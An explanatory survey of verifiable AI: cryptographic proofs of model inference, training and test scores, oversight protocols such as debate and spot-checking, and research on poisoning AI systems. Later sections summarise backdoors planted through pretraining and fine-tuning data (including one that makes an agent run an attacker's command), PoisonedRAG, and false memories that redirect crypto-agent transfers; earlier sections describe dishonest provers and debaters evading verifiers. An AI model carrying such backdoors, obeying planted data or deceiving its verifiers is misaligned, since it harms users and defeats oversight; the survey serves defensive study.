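*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a tiny part of each run. The company running the model commits to the weights in advance and to all the internal values after each run. The verifier then picks a random output neuron and asks for its value, its weights and the values that fed into it. If the sum is right, the verifier repeats the check on one of the neurons that fed into that neuron, and continues until the path reaches the input.

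Testing isolated neurons at random didn't work as well as testing a complete path connecting the answer to the prompt. When a company secretly uses a different model, the differences tend to show up only in the late layers, so a check on an early neuron would usually pass. Anchuri and colleagues describe the input layer as "an immutable anchor", though it is immutable only in that the company can't change it after the customer has sent it.

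They tested the method on pairs of models. One experiment used 3,522 photographs of dogs to compare two image classifiers of the same design, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The internal values differed enough to expose a substitution on every path they tried. They also tried to invent internal values that would hide a false answer, and failed across millions of paths.

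Those experiments cover particular attacks, and a cleverer one might succeed. If a cheat can confine the inconsistency to one neuron in a layer of N, a random path has at most a 1 in N chance of finding it. With 10,000 neurons, the verifier would need about 6,900 paths for an even chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

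The method makes more sense for an auditor who sends many queries. If each check has a 1% chance of catching a company that routinely uses a cheaper model, 300 checks have a 95% chance. The auditor has to trust that the company would cheat only in ways the test can detect, or that the penalty is large enough to deter cheating. The checks also reveal some of the model's weights. In another version, two servers run the same model and the verifier finds the step where they disagree, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

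### Test scores and training data

A buyer may care more about a model's overall quality than about any single answer. Companies publish test scores, but outsiders can't check them if the model's weights are secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses EZKL to prove such scores. The company proves the model's output for each test question and attaches a hash of the weights to every proof. Anyone can then compare the outputs with the correct answers. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can demand proof that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

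They demonstrated this on small models, including a miniature language model and one that recognises handwritten digits. Because proving was slow, they proposed "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later. This approach suits audits better than irreversible payments.

The company can also combine the proofs into one that reveals only the final score. This protects the model from people who would train a copy on its outputs, but it makes the score less useful. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse results for some groups. An outsider would need the separate outputs to discover this.

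A proven score can also be a poor measure of a model's ability. Errors in the answer key make the score inaccurate, and a company that trained its model on the test questions could prove an excellent score without breaking any rule of the proof system.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for proving facts about a model's training data. A company commits to its dataset and weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. It can then answer questions about the dataset, such as whether it contains a certain copyrighted image, and prove each answer without publishing the data. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

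Work on proofs of training has since reached larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times of 15.7 seconds for a 125-million-parameter model and 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the sum of the times for separate operations on a 512-token challenge, not the measured time to prove an entire training run.

In all of these systems, the commitment comes after somebody has collected the data. If an outsider had altered some of the images before the company committed to them, ZkAudit would correctly prove that the model was trained on the altered dataset.

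### Inside and outside the proof

Peng and colleagues divide zkML into proofs of training, testing and inference. Their definitions refer to "committed training data", a "declared test dataset" and a "declared input". In each case, the proof starts from data that somebody has supplied.

The table applies this to a company that has published a commitment to its model and proves that its answers came from that model. It assumes a sound proof system and a correct verifier.

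| Claim | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| The committed model gave this output for this committed input | Yes |
| The committed model is the one the company advertises | Only if someone has matched the commitment to that model |
| The company did not cut the reply short | In Sable, yes; in FlashProve, no |
| The original model, before conversion to whole numbers, would have given the same output | No |
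| The model got a certain score on a certain test | Yes, with a further proof of the kind South and colleagues built |
| The test's answer key is right | No |
| The weights came from training on a committed dataset | Yes, with a further proof of the kind ZkAudit uses |
| Nobody tampered with the dataset before the commitment | No |
| The documents in the prompt are true | No |
| The source of those documents is honest | No |
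| The model is good enough for the decision at hand | No |

A program can check where the data came from but not whether it is true, as with the employer's signature on the payslip. Proofs for computations that consult outside sources build on this idea.

The other methods also take the input as given, whether they use a secure chip, a committee that repeats the run, or a verifier who follows a path through the neurons. The choice of method affects how much work the check takes and whom a customer must trust, but it doesn't change any of the table's last three answers to yes.

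### A weakness in the mathematics

Every "yes" in the table holds only if nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement. That became doubtful for one large family of proofs on 6 December 2026, when Ethereum Foundation researchers published their warning about the elliptic curve BN254. An elliptic curve provides arithmetic that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, and many systems rely on that difficulty to keep their proofs short and sound. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers systems using the curve vulnerable to today's computers.

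It is unclear how practical an attack would be. White notes that the researchers didn't explain the weakness or estimate what an attack would cost. One of them, Justin Drake, wrote separately of a "material chance" that one forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, and thought the computing would cost much less than a thief could take. The cost could still be more than most people would spend to fake an AI model's output. The foundation told Tornado Cash's users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks and not to rush, so it presumably did not expect a theft within hours. It also said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

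The warning applies to some zkML tools. EZKL was built on the elliptic curve BN254, partly because Ethereum contracts can check proofs on it cheaply. Solberg writes that zkLLM and zkGPT use BN254 or another curve, BLS12-381, but doesn't specify which system uses which. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so the warning doesn't apply to them.

This is a failure of the proof, not of the input. A lender with a genuine payslip from an honest employer would be affected as much as one with a false payslip, because a valid proof on BN254 is no longer good evidence that the lender's model ran as described. Switching to a different curve or to hash functions would solve the problem for new proofs, but old proofs would also need evidence of when they were made. If an auditor in 2027 receives a proof of a test score dated 2024, they will need evidence that the proof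 existed in 2024, before anyone knew how to exploit the weakness.

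## Can a proof cover answers taken from an outside source?

Replacing a weak curve would restore the guarantee that a model ran correctly on a given input. But many AI systems don't have all their input when they start. They search the web, query a database or ask an expert partway through a task, and each answer can affect what they ask next.

This is oracle-aided computation, with the web, the database or the expert as the black box. The statement to prove changes from M(x) = y to

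M^O(x) = y

where O is the source that the program can question. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give two examples. In one, an AI system drafts a report on whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the source is a physician. In the other, an AI system designs a drug, and the source is a laboratory test. For Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the source can also be a search engine, a camera or another piece of software.

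AI safety researchers study these computations because of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Somebody has to judge its drafts to train it, and a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but having a lawyer read an entire contract for each piece of feedback would be far too expensive. The goal is for a powerful but untrusted model to prove that the lawyer would approve every passage, while the lawyer reads only a few.

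The methods behind zkML don't extend to answers from an outside source. A question to the source is a string of 0s and 1s, and many of these methods replace the 0s and 1s with large random numbers. A computer can still add such numbers, but a source such as a lawyer can't answer a question made of them. Researchers say a proof method "relativises" if it works with any source, and several famous theorems about proofs don't relativise.

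### One answer can decide the output

Suppose a program asks a source 1,000 yes/no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer changes the output. A dishonest prover can use 999 genuine answers and one false one, and do everything else correctly. A verifier who checks k of the answers against the source finds the false one with probability k ÷ 1,000. For a 99% chance of finding it, the verifier must ask 990 questions, only ten fewer than running the whole program would take.

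Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that this problem has no general solution. Whatever the proof system, for any running time t there are computations of t steps for which the verifier must ask a number of questions roughly proportional to t. For some computations in which the prover has to supply a hidden solution, the proof can't be short either. These limits hold even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages, and even if the proof only has to be secure against cheaters with limited computing power.

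Barbara and colleagues use a random function as the source, so knowing some of its answers reveals nothing about the others. Real sources usually have more structure, and a proof system can sometimes exploit it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a source whose answers lie on a single polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier can test the prover's entire record by querying the source at one random point. A database can take this form, but its operator then has to answer questions about points that correspond to no entry, which a physician couldn't do.

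### Two models that argue

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In a small experiment, models competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

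In the theory behind that proposal, the honest model might need an impossibly long time to make its case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found protocols in which it needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and in which the judge asks the source a fixed number of questions however long the computation is. In the basic method, cross-examination, one model, Alice, writes out every step of the computation, including the source's answers. The other, Bob, points to a step that is supposedly wrong. The judge checks only that step, and questions the source only if the step depends on it. In the even-or-odd example, an honest Bob would point to the one false answer, and the judge would need one question instead of 990.

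The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a computation built from s simple logic gates. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, then 3 more for that gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it.

All this depends on Bob. Chen and colleagues point out that the two models must be equally capable and have a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. Even a truthful Bob can fail, because a dishonest Alice may construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way.

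Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect people to judge disputes only during training. Once the model is in use, its output stands unless Bob points out a flaw. UMA's oracle has the same weakness, because it accepts answers that nobody disputes.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs only one prover and no honest opponent. They assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if somebody changes a small fraction of the source's answers. They call that fraction ε. One of their protocols works as follows:

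1. The prover runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a commitment to the record.
2. The prover gives an ordinary proof that the program, when it receives the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks q entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those q questions to the source and rejects the output if any answer differs from the record.

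The commitment has to come first. A prover who knew which entries the verifier would pick could leave those alone and falsify others.

If the claimed output is false, robustness guarantees that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false. Each random check misses them with a probability of less than 1 − ε, so

chance that all q checks miss ≤ (1 − ε)^q

If the prover has falsified 1% of the answers, a verifier who makes 200 checks will still miss every falsified answer about 13% of the time. For a 99% chance of catching the prover, the number of checks, q, must satisfy 0.99^q ≤ 0.01, so q must be at least ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 458.2. The verifier therefore needs 459 checks, whether the program asked 100,000 questions or 100 million.

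| Share of answers falsified | Checks needed for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The same program can be robust on one input and fragile on another. For example, a program might run 1,000 laboratory tests and report the majority result. If 700 tests pass, a prover who wants to report a failure has to falsify 201 results, and a verifier who repeats 21 tests is very likely to find a false one. If only 505 pass, the prover has to falsify just six, and the verifier would have to repeat more than half the tests to be equally confident. The proof doesn't show which case applies, so the verifier has to assume that the computation is robust, and the guarantee doesn't hold if it isn't.

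Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should work when a decision depends on very few questions, but it doesn't make the even-or-odd program robust. If that program asks each of its 1,000 questions in five wordings and takes the majority each time, a prover can flip the output by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% without the rewording, and random checks would have to cover about 3,900 of them. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

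*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient version that replaces the commitment with a saved copy of the prover. It applies when the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls. After the model computes its record, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The model can't adjust an answer to fit earlier questions because it has no memory of them. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. The method uses no cryptography, so a discovery like the weakness in BN254 would not affect it.

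Guan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their source was a classifier that predicts a digit from six pixels. Their program queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, whether the program made 256 or 67 million. The error probability was 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the program only when there were more than about seven million questions, and on the largest programs the prover took about 60 times as long as a plain run. The task was also very robust. By the formula above, 76 checks give an error of 2^−40 only if a false output requires falsifying about 30% of the answers. If falsifying 1% were enough, reaching the same error would take about 2,760 checks.

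### Sources that sign their answers

Chiesa and colleagues instead assume that the source signs each answer together with the question. The prover keeps the signed record and proves that every signature is valid and that the program, given those answers, produces the claimed output. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so a conventional proof system can cover it, and the verifier never has to contact the source. The method works even for the even-or-odd program, because the prover would have to forge a signature to change even one answer.

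They were mainly interested in privacy. Suppose a company wants to prove that its new molecule passed a laboratory's toxicity test without revealing the molecule's structure. If the laboratory doesn't sign its results, a business partner can confirm them only by ordering the test again, which requires a sample of the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can keep such secrets for every oracle-aided computation, even if the verifier can work for much longer than the computation takes. Adding a debate opponent doesn't change this. With signatures, the company can hide the molecule, the questions and the answers, and still prove that the laboratory signed the results.

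This protocol relies heavily on the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. A physician could sign medical judgements, a laboratory could sign its test results, and secure hardware could sign answers from a database.

The theory also treats the source as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, but real sources are less consistent. If a laboratory test is noisy, a prover could order it ten times and use the one favourable result, which would carry a genuine signature. An undated price would also keep its valid signature after the market had moved. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, suggest including a database's version number in each question. This would expose an outdated answer, but it wouldn't stop a prover from repeating a noisy test.

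### Updating a proof as the work proceeds

People often use AI systems over many exchanges, with each request building on the last. Goldwasser and Kalai designed short proofs for this situation. The prover updates the proof after every step, without keeping or repeating the earlier computation. One version is for signed sources and another is for robust computations.

With signed sources, anybody can check the proof without querying the source. The version for robust computations still relies on spot checks, and the verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a public check can't replace the secret-key check if it follows fixed rules, uses only short public parameters and makes few queries. This is true even for a program that just takes a majority vote. If everybody can work out which answers a check will examine, a dishonest prover can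 falsify the others. The secret-key version therefore doesn't suit a smart contract, since every node must be able to repeat the contract's checks.

Robustness is also harder to achieve partway through a computation. The outcome of a 700 to 300 vote can stay the same despite many false answers, but a single false answer changes a running tally, such as 412 passes so far. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore require robustness in each intermediate state that the proof certifies, which is a much stronger condition than robustness in the final output.

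### When the source itself is wrong

These methods catch a prover who misreports the source, but they rely on the source's answers being correct. If somebody has poisoned a web page, a verifier who spot-checks the prover's record will read the same page and find that the prover quoted it accurately. A signature can be valid even when the signed answer is false. In a debate, Bob may know that the page is false, but the judge in the formal model settles the dispute by consulting the page, so an honest Bob loses.

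Robustness gives some protection here. If changing up to 1% of the answers can't change the output, it doesn't matter whether the prover or a poisoner changed them. But both parties' changes count toward the same 1%. Suppose a poisoner has made 0.6% of the program's answers false. The prover then has to falsify only slightly more than another 0.4% to change the output, and catching that with 99% probability takes 1,149 checks instead of 459. If the poisoner alone falsifies more than 1% of the answers, the output can be wrong even with an honest prover, and no number of checks against the source would reveal it.

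The 1% is a share of the answers the program receives, not of everything in the source. In a hypothetical archive of a million documents, a poisoner alters 100, or 0.01%. If all 100 are about the same drug, and the program reads them among 120 documents to answer a question about that drug, 83% of what it reads is false.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, describes the same difficulty with human judges. People may get only a small share of their usual questions wrong, but trained debaters could steer a debate towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. The post proposes letting Bob overwrite the source's answers to a limited share of questions, so that Alice can win only with an argument that still holds after those changes.

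A commenter objected that the questions relevant to any one case are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could overwrite every answer that matters. This seems a serious problem if the limit applies to all possible questions. Applying the limit to the questions debaters ask would avoid the problem, but the guarantee would then depend on errors being rare among those questions, which is doubtful.

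Consulting more sources, like taking the median of several price reports, helps only if the sources' errors are independent. UK AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. It adds that human judges' biases are highly correlated, so a panel may share the same mistake.

Robustness allows for a limited number of wrong answers. A loan that depends on one price has no such margin, because a single false answer means that all its answers are false. The loan's collateral factor provides a margin only for the size of the error in that price.

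## What has poisoned data been shown to do to AI systems with guarantees?

Robustness protects an output only while the false data stays within the margin. Researchers test how much false data AI systems can tolerate through data poisoning, which means altering the data a system learns from or consults in order to change what it does. Most of the published experiments used systems with no formal guarantee, meaning that no proof, attestation or certificate covered the result. Formal guarantees appear in two areas of this research, one on certificates that small changes to an image cannot alter a prediction and the other on proofs that a model treats groups of people alike.

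### Certificates of robustness

Changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake a ship for a truck. A certificate of robustness rules this out for changes up to a stated size. A common way to get one is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p₁ of the copies gives that answer and a share p₂ gives the runner-up, no change smaller than r can alter the result, where

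r = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.25 and only two possible answers, 98% agreement among the copies gives a radius r of about 0.51, while 60% agreement gives about 0.06. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a distance of 0.5 equals changing every colour value by about 1% of its range. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the shares are estimated from a sample of noisy copies.

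In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) designed poisoned data to weaken these certificates. They altered training images from one class by amounts too small to notice and left the labels correct. They trained classifiers from scratch and tested them on unaltered images. The target classes were ships in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the digit 8 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

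They tried three training methods that are meant to produce large radii. One simply adds noise to the training images. MACER directly maximises the certified radius, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the classifier. These are the results with σ at 0.25, where "certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier got right with a radius above zero:

| Target | Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
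|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Added noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| Ships | MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Ships | SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |
| Digit 8 | Added noise | 0.896 | 0.325 | 98.9% | 72.0% |
| Digit 8 | MACER | 0.915 | 0.431 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| Digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.896 | 0.672 | 99.2% | 93.2% |

Mehra and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of more than 30%. The reduction was that large in all six of their tests on ships, but in only five of the nine on the digit 8.

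The training methods did protect against poison made for a different purpose. An older poison, designed for ordinary training, cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4%, but with noise added during training, accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The new poison worked because it was optimised against robust training. Poison made for one of the three methods also reduced the radii of the other two. The optimisation took too much computation to run on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and that was left for future work.

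Every certificate in these experiments stayed valid. The certification procedure measures whatever classifier it is applied to, and it correctly computes a smaller radius for a poisoned one. A customer with nothing to compare it with would see only a valid certificate for a radius of 0.06, but a developer who knows what radius to expect could notice the drop, which is more warning than bZx got from its price feed.

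A second problem is that the certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. The averages partly hide this because Mehra and colleagues, who had the correct labels, counted the radius as zero whenever the classifier was wrong. In ordinary use nobody has the labels, so if poisoning makes a classifier consistently call a ship a truck, the procedure will certify "truck".

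A different kind of certificate covers the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes methods that treat training and prediction as one computation and apply smoothing to all of it. The certificate guarantees that a prediction would have been the same if someone had altered up to a certain amount of the training data. This is much closer to what a victim of poisoning needs, provided the attacker alters no more than that amount.

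### Fairness proofs on data the company chose

A lender can prove how far its model's approval rates differ between groups, as Uddin and colleagues did with mortgage data, but the result depends on which applications the lender used.

In an invented example, a lender's model approves 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. For an audit, the lender selects 1,000 past applications from each group but chooses women with unusually high incomes, so the model approves 59% of them. The lender can then validly prove that the approval gap in those 2,000 applications is one percentage point, even though the gap among all applicants is 20 points.

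*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines published systems for this kind of proof and finds that two, P2NIA and Confidential-PROFITT, are vulnerable to forged data if the audited company supplies the dataset. The same applies to the first stage of *OATH* (2024), in which the company proves that its model is fair on a "calibration" dataset.

OATH's second stage uses real clients' queries. While the model is in use, the auditor receives commitments to the queries and the model's answers. The auditor later checks a sample of them, without seeing the model, to confirm that the answers came from the certified model and were fair across groups. This catches a company that gets a fair model certified and then uses another one.

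The number of answers the auditor must check levels off as the total grows, as with spot checks on a robust computation. With 1,000 random answers from each group, the estimated gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be obvious.

This seems the right response to the problem because the clients now decide what goes into the audit, but the audit then depends on what they submit. If an applicant overstates their income, the sample contains the false figure. Honest mistakes, such as the misread code in the mortgage data, matter too.

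Computing time is becoming less of an excuse for avoiding such audits. *OATH* reports running 1,343 times faster than earlier work on neural networks, and *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's for logistic regression, a simple kind of model.

### Getting false data into a training set

Mehra and colleagues assumed that an attacker could alter the training images. It was unclear whether anyone could do this in practice until Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how developers collect their data. The systems they studied had no formal guarantee, and the work is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains why later researchers take the threat seriously.

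Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later, sometimes years later, and by then some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. Whoever buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied.

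Their second finding is that an attacker can get a false edit into the official Wikipedia snapshots that AI developers download, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia copies articles into these snapshots in a predictable order, so an edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot after volunteers correct the live page. A contract that reads a spot price has the same weakness, since the price only has to be false at the moment the contract reads it.

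The researchers reported the weakness to the datasets' maintainers without poisoning any dataset. Six of the ten datasets then adopted a check that compares each downloaded picture with a hash of the original. The check detects whether a new domain owner has swapped a picture since the maintainer first saw it, but not whether the original picture was misleading.

Web pages also contain text that their owners didn't write. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under an article would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

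0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of all pages. That sounds small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used.

To avoid harming anyone, the researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages instead of posting them. The true figure could be lower, because many sites block automated posting in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal. Other developers also use different filters.

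### How much poison is enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison in it. They trained 72 language models from scratch, none with a formal guarantee. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish after a certain phrase.

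The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. A safety margin expressed as a share of the data can therefore be very misleading. A rule that tolerated 1% false data in the largest dataset, which had 260 billion tokens, would allow 2.6 billion false tokens, over 6,000 times the amount that was enough for the attack. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 250 comments into a dataset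 would take roughly 190,000 attempts, a large but not implausible amount of spam.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour, though people often quote it as if it did. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a more complicated hidden behaviour, which was to run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine. These models also had no formal guarantee. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, called pretraining, and used clean data for the rest.

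Agents trained with no poisoned documents, or with 250, never issued the command. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent responded most often to a trigger made of ordinary text that some users' requests would contain anyway. It issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. Those figures fell to 1.8% and 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant.

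Normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

Small amounts of poisoned data can also affect fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular job and uses far less data. *PoisonForge* (2026) put ten poisoned examples into training sets of about 1,000 and tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the poison succeeded 38.8% of the time on the targeted task and affected other tasks 0.47% of the time. Larger models were not consistently safer.

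*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the idea that poisoning takes a constant number of examples. Its experiments trained models to learn a harmless hidden behaviour, answering Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for one model but 400 were not. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes at once, which was 128 here. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the whole set exceeded 64,000 examples, because a batch then contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. But with 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect reached between 42% and 62% in every run, even among 400,000 clean ones. When the size of the training set was fixed, the effect first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew, so a dataset with fewer poisoned examples can produce a stronger effect.

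The evidence on later training is also mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether one would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference from a clean model was under three percentage points. The smallest model kept a larger part of the effect. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger agents kept more of it, with attack success after all the later training rising from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest.

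The two results may be compatible. A general preference between companies could fade whenever later training changes how a model talks about similar subjects, while a response to a specific trigger could survive if that training never includes the trigger. This explanation is a guess, and all of these models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

None of this would invalidate a proof of training of the kind that ZkAudit produces.

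### False memories and planted documents

An attacker can corrupt what a model reads while it is running, without changing its training data. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did this to cryptocurrency agents in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. The agents had no formal guarantee. They ran on ElizaOS, a framework whose users had built agents that together managed more than $25 million. An ElizaOS agent keeps a record of past conversations and consults it before acting. In the version Patlan and colleagues studied, all users and platforms shared that record.

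Patlan and colleagues planted a false history in an AI agent's memory through one chat platform. When a user on another platform later asked the agent to transfer money, it sent the money to the wrong address. This test used worthless tokens on a test network. They also got an agent to send a small amount of real ETH with a simpler attack, a request planted in a social media reply. Telling the agent to treat outside text as data, not instructions, stopped the simpler attack but not the false memory.

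The security around the agent worked. The agent's software kept its keys secret, the signature on the transfer was genuine, and the blockchain executed the transfer correctly. Drift's signers were in much the same position when they approved changes they had misunderstood.

They then built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, with 564 attack cases, and ran it on four models available in early 2025. Instructions hidden in outside data almost never worked on the strongest model, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time, probably because the model treated its own history as trustworthy. All four models are now old, so the 55.1% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Even then, extra training could partly fix the weakness. It cut the attack success rate on a different model from 85.1% to 1.7%, though on simpler tasks.

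A proof or a secure chip would not have helped, because the false history was already in the database that the agent was supposed to read. Allen and colleagues note that a trustworthy source is often a good sign of trustworthy data. However, an agent's own memory looks like a very trustworthy source even when it holds false data.

Many AI systems also look up documents before answering a question. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The attacked system had no formal guarantee. As in the hypothetical drug archive, a few false documents can be enough because the model is given only the documents that best match the question.

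### Has it happened outside experiments?

None of these works reports a real incident in which someone used false input to defeat an AI decision that carried a valid proof or attestation. They are experiments and surveys, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Carlini and colleagues likewise knew of no real attack on a web-scale training dataset, but that was in 2023.

There have been few opportunities to see how poisoned data affects AI systems with guarantees, because none of the four large vendors that Ansari examined offered proofs or certificates for individual answers in September 2026. An attacker trying to mislead a commercial AI system today will rarely encounter a proof.

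Two cases come close to a real attack on a verified AI system. At Makina, a valid cryptographic proof covered the instruction that read the distorted pools, and the loss was real, but the software was ordinary accounting code rather than an AI model. In the ElizaOS experiment, an AI model made the decision and real money moved, but no proof covered the decision, and the attackers were researchers testing their own agent.

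Outsiders might also struggle to recognise an incident. If a lender's model approved a loan based on a false income and the lender kept the application private, anyone could check the proof, but only people with access to the application could find out that the income was false.

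## Which defences for AI inputs have been tried, and what do they leave open?

A lender can produce a valid proof from a false income figure, so it also needs evidence that the figure is accurate. Engineers have built tools that record where a photo or figure came from, and others that limit how much false training data can affect a model.

### How a camera signs a photo

Provenance is a record of where data came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records, which Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon back. An insurer could use the standard to require that photos of damage come straight from a camera before an AI model assesses them.

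C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how a camera makes a record:

1. The camera computes a hash of the photo.
2. It writes a list of statements, called assertions, such as which camera model took the photo. One assertion contains the hash.
3. It bundles the assertions together and signs the bundle with its private key.
4. It stores the signed record, called a manifest, inside the image file.

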